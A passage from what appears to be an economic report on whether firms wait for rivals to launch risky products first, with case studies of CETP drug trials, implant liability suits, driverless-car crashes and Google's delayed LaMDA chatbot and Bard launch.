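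| Evacetrapib | Eli Lilly | 2012 | Stopped in 2015 for lack of benefit |

The rivals had reason to think their drugs were different. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, apparently through an effect of the molecule unrelated to CETP. Other companies could check whether their own drugs did the same. Merck began its main trial of 30,000 patients only after a safety study of about 1,600 went well. Similar drugs often differ in this way. Krieger cites a study of AstraZeneca's projects in which only about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended target.

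The companies were right that their drugs did not share torcetrapib's danger, but the drugs were based on the same theory, that raising HDL cholesterol would prevent heart attacks. Pfizer's trial had not settled whether the theory was true because the side effect obscured the result. Roche, Merck and Lilly then tested it on more than 58,000 patients in total, and none brought its drug to market. The risk correlation between two products can therefore be low for one kind of failure and high for another. A follower that studies only why the leader's product was dangerous may still repeat the leader's other mistakes.

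Merck and Lilly also did not wait for each other or for Roche. Merck began its main trial before Roche had reported results, and Lilly began its own five months after Roche's drug had failed. Each chose to risk a trial because the potential market was worth billions of dollars a year.

### When lawsuits drive suppliers away

Liability can keep products off the market for years without any firm waiting for a rival. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading jaw implant in the US, and each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million.

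DuPont and other large suppliers stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. The lawsuits had started over jaw and breast implants, but the withdrawals also affected products such as heart valves and pacemakers. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36% after 1990 relative to other medical devices. Implant patents by US firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just a loss of demand, was an important cause of the decline.

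No supplier could gain by letting another go first, since the next one to sell polymer for implants would have faced the same lawsuits for the same few cents. In the terms of this report, liability had reduced V2 as well as V1. The suppliers had left the market, and a change in the law could bring them back. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

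Device makers come closer to waiting when they are sued themselves. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Its competitors in that category also applied less often, though their decline was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuit ended, and the companies' patenting did not slow at any point.

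Most of this decline is probably delay, because firms that had given up on a category would not have kept inventing and then returned to it. The competitors' delay is consistent with waiting to see how the courts would rule. The company being sued had other reasons to hold back, including the risk that lawyers would treat a safer new design as proof that the old one was defective.

### When drug and device makers wait

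The clearest signs of waiting are among companies developing drugs with the same biological mechanism, which slow down when a rival's results are due. When the mechanisms differ, a rival's result mainly affects how crowded the market will be. Followers also benefit when approval standards are unclear, for both drugs and devices, because the first applicant pays to find out what the regulator wants.

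Weak patents should have the same effect, although none of these studies tests it directly. Once a drug's patent has expired, any company can test it for a new disease, but competitors selling the same cheap pills would share the benefit. If that pushes the leader payoff below zero, as it can, nobody runs the trial. But a company with a strong patent on its own molecule loses protected sales every year it waits, and it can start a trial now and stop if a rival fails. Under those conditions drug companies race, even when the best product is likely to beat the first.

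Drug companies must run trials before they sell anything, so a rival can often learn that a type of drug is dangerous before anyone has launched one. Most software needs no approval before launch, and its faults may become visible only once the public is using it. A rival's launch is therefore a more important source of information for software companies than for drug companies, which gives them more reason to wait.

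Software companies also rely less on patents, and they can often build a version of a rival's product without repeating years of mandatory tests. Even in the fastest period DiMasi and Paquette studied, the second drug typically arrived more than a year after the first. If a follower can catch up in a few months, the leader has less time alone in the market and the follower loses less by waiting. Software firms should therefore be more willing than drug companies to let a rival go first, unless the first firm can keep its users or learn from them to improve its product quickly.

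## Did crashes make driverless-car firms wait?

After each serious driverless-car failure since 2018, most rivals carried on. The firms that stopped had usually run out of money or had no working product. If crashes made firms wait for one another, the effect should be visible in this industry, because its crashes are public, regulators can take a whole fleet off the road, and several companies have spent years developing similar products.

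### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if necessary, was distracted by a phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving.

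Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state eight days later, and Uber closed its operation there in May. It resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December, about nine months after the crash. Two years later, Uber handed its self-driving unit, which had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, to the startup Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora.

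A few other companies also paused. Toyota stopped its US road tests, saying the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. nuTonomy stopped at the request of the city of Boston and resumed within weeks. Nvidia, which supplied chips to Uber, came closest to saying it was learning from a rival's failure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said good engineers should wait to see whether the accident could teach them something. Toyota and Nvidia gave no end date, but both later resumed road tests. All three companies paused only testing, and none had a finished driverless service to hold back.

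The two leading developers kept going. Nine days after the Tempe crash, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, agreed to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. Its chief executive had already said he was confident that its technology could have handled the situation. In May, the investment firm SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company.

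Regulators mostly confined the penalty to Uber. Two weeks after the crash, California began accepting applications to test cars with nobody behind the wheel, under rules it had approved in February. It gave Waymo the first of these permits in October.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

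California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, in part by not showing officials the video of the dragging. Cruise said it had played them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

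Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. By spring 2024, it was testing again with human drivers. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition.

Little of Cruise's punishment was a first-mover penalty. Cruise was the first to fail badly, but Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public three years earlier. Cruise could also have avoided the part of the punishment that came from incomplete disclosure by telling regulators what had happened, without waiting for another firm to go first.

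Waymo, the rival most exposed to any fallout, kept operating in the same city. In March 2024, state regulators let it expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco, despite objections from local governments. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Some of the new riders may have come from Cruise, but Waymo was also adding cars and cities, so the figures do not show how much it gained from Cruise's exit.

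### Waymo's slow start and its safety record

Waymo began work in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026). Waymo was ahead of its rivals for most of that time, so it was not waiting for a rival to show that a driverless service could work. It may have started slowly because its product was unfinished or because it judged the risk too high regardless of what its rivals did.

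Waymo has since grown very fast. Its cars had covered 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, so they drove further in those nine months than in all the previous years.

Waymo compares its crashes over those 271.3 million miles with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury (about 180, compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo later had problems.

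IIHS found a smaller but still large advantage in its own study, which covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers did. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

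IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes its driverless miles. Customers therefore cannot tell whether a rival's cars are as safe as Waymo's, which makes the companies more likely to share a reputation.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. In May 2026 it suspended them to improve how its software handled construction zones, and it also paused its Atlanta service because of problems with flooded roads (Tolomia, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones or closed ramps. The freeway rides resumed in July, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

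The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California.

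Two recalls followed, each apparently covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The other recall followed a collision and concerned police directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated its software for that problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal regulators were also examining whether an earlier update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

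Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the closed-lane incidents, and its penalty was limited to losing its freeway rides. Waymo kept its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

Its rivals kept expanding. Tesla brought its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, to Dallas by 19 November, two days after the ban became public. In early December it enlarged its service area in Austin and said the Cybercab would start in Miami on 10 December (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Zoox, which Amazon owns, had begun giving rides to its employees in Santa Monica by 25 November (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). It then added eight San Francisco neighbourhoods, though only for people from its waitlist. By late November, Uber and its partners Lucid and Nuro had also begun testing cars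 without drivers in Silicon Valley (Maxwell, 2026, *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*).

Zoox and Waymo also kept expanding in the months after Waymo's first freeway pause in May. Zoox recalled its entire fleet in July after one of its cars drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. Yet by September it had started its first airport service and was beginning supervised tests in Houston and San Diego, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described Waymo's latest expansion.

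Companies plan expansions months ahead, so announcements made in the few weeks after the November ban are weak evidence of how rivals reacted. They do show that nobody thought the ban serious enough to postpone those plans. The announcements were also about new cities and neighbourhoods, whereas Waymo's worst problems were on freeways. A rival may still delay a freeway service until Waymo returns. The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, so every other company now knows what it will probably have to prove.

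Rules seem to have affected where Tesla launched more than when. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla's robotaxis are concentrated in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions, and that human drivers still supervise its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules. If only one state penalizes a company, the company may simply make its next launch in another state.

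### Does one firm's crash damage trust in the others?

Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) suggest that the 2018 crashes damaged trust in driverless cars generally. In late 2017, 63% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In AAA's April 2018 survey of about 1,000 adults, the figure was 73%. By then a Tesla using driver-assistance software had also crashed, killing its driver, so Uber's crash may not explain the whole rise. AAA did not ask about particular companies, but most companies developing self-driving cars had not been involved in either crash.

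Fear did not rise similarly after the Cruise crash. In early 2023, 68% of drivers were afraid of driverless cars, compared with 66% in early 2024. Many people were already wary and may have learned little from the crash. Waymo's ridership was also growing quickly at the time. A company that needs only a few hundred thousand riders can grow even if most of the country would refuse to ride.

Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus humans*, ran five experiments in which a total of 1,267 participants read about traffic crashes. Participants tended to rate a crash as more severe when it involved a self-driving car than when it involved only human drivers. This was true whether the crash caused an injury or a death, and whether or not the self-driving car was to blame.

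De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern for liability in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*. Another driver was at fault in the accidents they described, but participants still held the maker of a driverless car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, because they more readily imagined how the driverless car might have avoided the accident. In the Cruise case, another driver was at fault for the first collision but not for the dragging.

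People may blame the technology less when a human shares control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame for a pedestrian's death between a human and a machine sharing control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. Similarly, prosecutors in the Tempe case charged the employee behind the wheel with negligent homicide and decided not to charge Uber.

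A firm can therefore reduce the penalty for going first by starting with a human in the car. Waymo did this when it launched its paid service in Phoenix in 2018, and Tesla did the same in Austin in 2025. This makes waiting for a rival less attractive, because the firm can limit the risk without giving up as much. None of these studies measured whether customers of one robotaxi company leave after another company's crash, which would matter most for V2.

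### Waiting, or not ready?

None of the main driverless-car companies meets the opening section's test for a firm that is waiting for a rival. Under that test, a waiting firm has a finished product, launches it soon after the rival succeeds and pulls back if the rival fails.

| Company | What it did | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Paused road tests after Uber's crash in 2018 | To learn from the failure, but it had no service to launch |
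| Uber | Gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 | Cost, after its own crash |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | Closed in October 2022, a year before the Cruise crash | Its owners stopped funding it |
| Motional (Hyundai and Aptiv) | Stopped its rides in May 2024 and postponed its driverless launch to 2026 | Aptiv had stopped funding it |
| Cruise (GM) | Left the robotaxi business in December 2024 | Cost, after its own crash |
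| Zoox | Opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 | It was developing a new kind of vehicle, with no steering wheel |
| Tesla | Launched in Austin in June 2025 | Its software was not ready earlier |

Tesla launched its robotaxi service almost five years after Waymo, but it probably wasn't waiting for Waymo to take the first risk. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. When the service started, it had only 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee inside, and served a small group of invited customers. Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla about videos that appeared to show its cars breaking traffic laws. If Tesla had been holding back a finished product, it would probably have launched on a larger scale.

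Tesla also had less to learn from Waymo than its later launch suggests. It relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can be safe, but it provides little evidence on whether cameras alone are enough.

Motional is harder to classify. At the end of January 2024, almost four months after the Cruise crash, Aptiv announced that it would stop funding the company. Aptiv cited cost, but an investor made more pessimistic by the crash could give the same reason. A crash at one company can affect another through its investors, even if the second company's engineers and customers are not worried, and outsiders would see only an ordinary shortage of money.

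Uber may have gained the most from going second, though there is no sign it planned to. It stopped paying to develop its own technology, kept its customers and now offers them rides in other companies' driverless cars. It could do this because its main asset was a ride-hailing app, which held its value while others worked on the cars. A company whose only product is a driverless car has to spend heavily every year it waits, so it can't wait nearly as long.

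Waymo's rivals also had reasons to hurry. A robotaxi company needs permits, depots and mapped streets in each new city, and the first one there can win customers before the others arrive. The failures badly hurt Uber and Cruise, but rivals seem to have treated them as mistakes they could avoid rather than as warnings about driverless cars in general.

### Does delay cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), before any company had opened a driverless service to the public. They compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing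 the cars early saved more lives in nearly every case over the first years and in every case over the long run. In some cases the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

The early cars in this model cause deaths that later, better cars would have avoided, but they replace human drivers who would have killed more people, and being on the road may help them improve faster. Waiting for certainty would also take a long time. In 2016, Kalra and another RAND researcher, Susan Paddock, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had travelled about that far by mid-2026.

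Waymo's data now allow a rough estimate of how many more injury crashes a delay would cause. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Three months without the service would therefore have meant about 150 more injury crashes. The true figure is probably lower, because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and human drivers would not have driven those miles.

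The main argument for waiting is that an early disaster could delay the technology longer than a cautious start would. Suppose a company can launch its cars now or in two years, and they would save the same number of lives each year they were on the road. Launching now carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leads to a ban, and launching later carries none. Waiting gives up two years of saved lives, so it would save more lives on average only if the ban lasted more than ten years. If launching later still carried a 10% chance of the same disaster, the ban would have to last more than 20 years.

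Bans on driverless cars have been short or narrow, and neither Arizona nor California stopped the whole industry. Uber was testing again after nine months. Cruise never restarted its driverless service, but Waymo soon gave far more rides than it and Cruise had given together. The case for waiting is stronger if an early launch also makes a disaster much more likely, or if the cars are not yet safer than human drivers, in which case launching early causes more deaths even without a ban.

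The crashes so far have also involved only one or a few cars at a time. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a faulty update could cause many of Waymo's 4,488 cars to fail on the same day. Regulators might then stop other companies' cars too, and it is hard to predict from the past few years how long they would keep those cars off the road.

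## Why did Google hold back its chatbot, and why did it stop?

Unlike most driverless-car companies, Google had a product that worked well in demonstrations, the chatbot LaMDA, and chose not to launch it. Google reversed that choice within weeks of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. LaMDA is therefore a better test than driverless cars of whether AI companies wait for a rival to go first.

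### Two failures before ChatGPT

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down 16 hours later, after users had goaded it into praising Hitler and posting other racist messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and explained that it had tested Tay with varied groups of users but had overlooked this kind of attack. It said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate such abuse. That December, it replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo.

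Microsoft tried Tay in the US because its earlier, similar chatbot, XiaoIce, had succeeded in China, where it had about 40 million users.

Tay's failure seems to have influenced Google for years. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz interviewed Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, who blamed the delay on worries about publicity and the memory of Tay. Yet Microsoft, which had released Tay, demonstrated a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google had released one.

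Meta released two chatbots before ChatGPT. BlenderBot, released in August 2022, attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. In November Meta released Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it invented plausible but false science.

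Galactica came too late to explain Google's caution, but it is a useful comparison with ChatGPT, which appeared two weeks later and whose output also included made-up facts. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica's output contained less fabricated content than other models' did, but that people had expected a finished product that could write their papers. OpenAI warned users about ChatGPT's errors at launch. If Pineau is right, a company can avoid part of the penalty by presenting its product more modestly, without waiting for a rival to launch first.

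Meta became more careful for a while. When it released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, it made researchers fill in a form to get access. LeCun said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. Somebody leaked the model a week later.

### What Google had, and when

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started building a chatbot called Meena as a side project in about 2018. His team wanted to give outsiders limited access to it in 2020, but Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*). Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined the project. The team then built a larger version and renamed it LaMDA.

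Google announced LaMDA in May 2021. The announcement, *LaMDA*, described a system that could talk about almost anything, and said the company's highest priority was to minimise risks such as bias and misinformation. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found Character.AI, frustrated that Google would not release their work. In 2024 Google reportedly paid the startup about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal, and both men returned to Google as part of it.

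*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that drafted several replies to each message, discarded any that it rated unsafe, and could look up facts before answering. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. The rest were unsupported, though not necessarily false, and the chatbot was still well behind people on both safety and factual support.

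In August 2022 Google let some users try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. They could use it only in a few structured scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) describes. Google therefore could not learn from this test how many people wanted an open-ended chatbot.

Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said in an interview that Google should not yet let people produce AI content in bulk without controls. He said it would not be responsible "for us to be the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). This is close to saying that Google did not want to go first. His statement is better evidence than later explanations because he did not know that a rival was about to succeed.

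In December, employees asked at a company meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers. Dean added that the technology was not ready for a broad launch.

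### Brand, advertising, reliability or slow management?

Fear for the brand is the best-supported explanation for Google's delay, since executives and former employees both described it, some of them before Google had to defend a delay. But only part of this fear amounts to a first-mover penalty, because false answers under Google's name could damage trust in its search engine whenever the chatbot launched. Waiting would help only if a rival's launch made the public more forgiving. TheWrap predicted this in early December 2022, arguing that ChatGPT would take criticism that Google would otherwise have received and teach people to be sceptical of chatbots.

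Google also had reason to protect its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for ads than a page of links. As in the earlier waiting game, income from an older product can keep a firm from going first even without a first-mover penalty.

Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and later ran Microsoft's AI division, has said that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" of LaMDA who thought it would never be safe and would undermine the search business (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*). His account is not neutral, since he had wanted to launch LaMDA and was by then working for a competitor. But executives were unlikely to say publicly that they were holding back a better product to protect advertising, so their silence is only weak evidence against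 that motive.

Pichai has emphasised LaMDA's faults. In an April 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, he said that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google's experience with search had given it a higher standard for releasing products. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he also said that LaMDA had not been trained enough on human feedback, which developers use to make a model's answers safer and more accurate. The 2022 research paper supports the view that LaMDA was unreliable. But ChatGPT was unreliable too, so LaMDA's faults explain the delay only if Google had more to lose from them than OpenAI did.

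Google co-founder Sergey Brin has put more of the blame on management. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, he said Google had invested too little in the technology and had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Google was able to move faster. The Information reported that after ChatGPT's launch, Google's chatbot team could prepare in a week a feature that might previously have taken a quarter.

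These explanations fit together fairly well. Google's leaders thought LaMDA would make embarrassing mistakes, and they lost little by waiting because Google had income from search. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team before a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, similarly told the Inquirer that Google lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

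It is less clear how long Google would have waited without ChatGPT. Nemade thinks it would have kept the technology to itself. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google dismissed after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned a full release at the end of 2022. Pichai suggested that in other circumstances Google would have launched its version about nine months later (The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*). None of these estimates is reliable, because Nemade had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, Lemoine had left on bad terms, and Pichai was defending his own decision.

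### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI employees, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It opened Claude to customers that month, after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

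Anthropic said it held Claude back because it was worried about encouraging other companies to go faster, whereas Google was worried about how a launch would affect Google itself. Anthropic's timing still looks like that of a firm waiting for a rival to go first, since it had a working product and launched it less than four months after ChatGPT's success. But once ChatGPT had encouraged other companies to go faster anyway, holding Claude back would have achieved much less.

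*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interpreted Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise more believable because a company that did not mean it would be unwilling to accept the loss. The researchers believed Anthropic had shown it was serious about safety by giving up possible revenue. One of them, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

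This interpretation assumes that Anthropic would have gained by going first. If going second was worth more than going first (V2 > V1), Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting, and its patience is weak evidence of its principles. Anthropic may not have expected to lose much, because in mid-2022 no chatbot of this kind had attracted a mass audience in the US. The sacrifice looks large in hindsight because ChatGPT succeeded. Anthropic also published its explanation only after the race had begun, too late to reassure rivals deciding whether to launch in 2022.

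### What ChatGPT's launch changed

OpenAI was a startup with no search business and much less of a reputation to protect, which fits the earlier prediction that the firm with the least to lose tends to go first. A Google employee told the Inquirer that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for".

ChatGPT's launch gave Google three new reasons to release its own chatbot. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, which showed there was demand. It also drew the first round of criticism for false answers. Finally, it threatened Google's search income, which Google had been able to protect by waiting.

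An invented example shows how much this can change a decision. Suppose chatbots have an even chance of becoming popular. If they do, launching first would give Google a chatbot worth 200 but cost it 50 in search income. Launching first would also damage its reputation by an expected 80. Once a rival's chatbot has proved popular, Google's would be worth only 120, because the rival keeps some of the users, but the expected damage to Google's reputation falls to 20. If Google stays out, it still loses 40 in search income to the rival.

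| | Before any launch | After a rival's success |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chatbot | 100 | 120 |
| Damage to reputation | −80 | −20 |
| Lost search income | −25 | −50 |
| Payoff from launching | −5 (V1) | 50 (V2) |
| Payoff from not launching | 0 | −40 |
| Gain from launching | −5 | 90 |

In this example, Google would not launch first but would hurry to launch second, even if the public had become no more forgiving. With the damage to its reputation still at 80, launching second would be worth −10, compared with −40 for staying out. A company may therefore rush out a product it expects to lose from, because a rival's launch has removed the option of leaving things as they were.

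Google may also have underestimated how much OpenAI gained from human feedback. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that the company had spent two years using feedback from people to improve its models. Shazeer reported that engagement rose by more than 30% when Character.AI first used such feedback. A company that doesn't release its chatbot gets much less of it.

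### The Bard error

Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" for quicker safety reviews, the Inquirer reported, citing the New York Times. By early 2023 it was testing a search page that could answer questions directly, according to CNBC. On 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented its new version of Bing, which used OpenAI's technology.

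An advertisement for Bard included a false answer that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by over 7%, or about $100 billion (ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*). The shares were down about 9% at their lowest that day.

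Investors probably cared less about Google's mistake than about the possibility that Microsoft was ahead. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained factual errors, and Microsoft soon limited the length of chats after some users reported disturbing conversations. If investors had been punishing errors, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too, but they suffered no comparable fall.

The comparison is imperfect because search mattered far more to Alphabet's profits than to Microsoft's, and people noticed Bing's errors several days later. Google also gave a presentation in Paris on the day Alphabet's shares fell, which may have disappointed investors for other reasons. Still, if investors mainly feared that Google had fallen behind, then much of the $100 billion loss was a penalty for being late, and other companies would have learned that waiting was dangerous. Alphabet's shares had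 recovered by May.

Pressure to catch up lowered Google's standard for launching. Jen Gennai, who led its responsible AI work, told colleagues that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a release, where Google might once have wanted 99%. Child safety still required 100% (Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023)). One employee wrote in February that "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Google opened Bard to the public in the US and Britain on 21 March.

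Google also tried to protect its search engine from Bard's mistakes. It gave the chatbot a separate name, and the head of the project told employees that Bard was "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

Google partly meets the opening section's test for a firm that was waiting for a rival. Its executives had said that they did not want to go first, and it launched within four months of a rival's success. But Bard still needed work, so LaMDA was not quite a finished product that Google could release at once. ChatGPT led Google to accept a lower standard of safety, which suggests that Google could have launched something similar earlier if it had been willing to accept the same faults.

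Releasing Bard after ChatGPT did little to protect Google from criticism. TheWrap had reasonably predicted that ChatGPT would make the public more tolerant, but people compared Bard with Google's search engine as well as with ChatGPT.

### How long did the penalty last?

Companies have since launched several consumer AI products that failed in public. They usually withdrew the faulty feature for months at most and kept the rest of the product running.

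| Product | What the company withdrew | How long | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini image generator (Google, 2024) | Pictures of people | About six months, longer for non-paying users | Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October 2025 |
| AI Overviews (Google, 2024) | Some types of answer, but not the feature | No general withdrawal | Reached 1.5 billion users |
| News summaries (Apple, 2025) | Summaries of news and entertainment alerts | About eight months | Record iPhone sales in late 2025 |
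| Grok image editing (xAI, 2026) | Edits that undressed real people | Permanent restriction, and blocks of up to three weeks in some countries | No clear sign of a lasting loss |

Google renamed its Bard chatbot to Gemini in February 2024. That month Gemini's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from depicting people. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on the following Monday. Fortune (2024) reported that Brin admitted the company had got it wrong but said any language model would say strange things if people tested it deeply enough. Competitors kept their image generators running. Google released a new image model in August 2025, and its pictures helped make Gemini popular.

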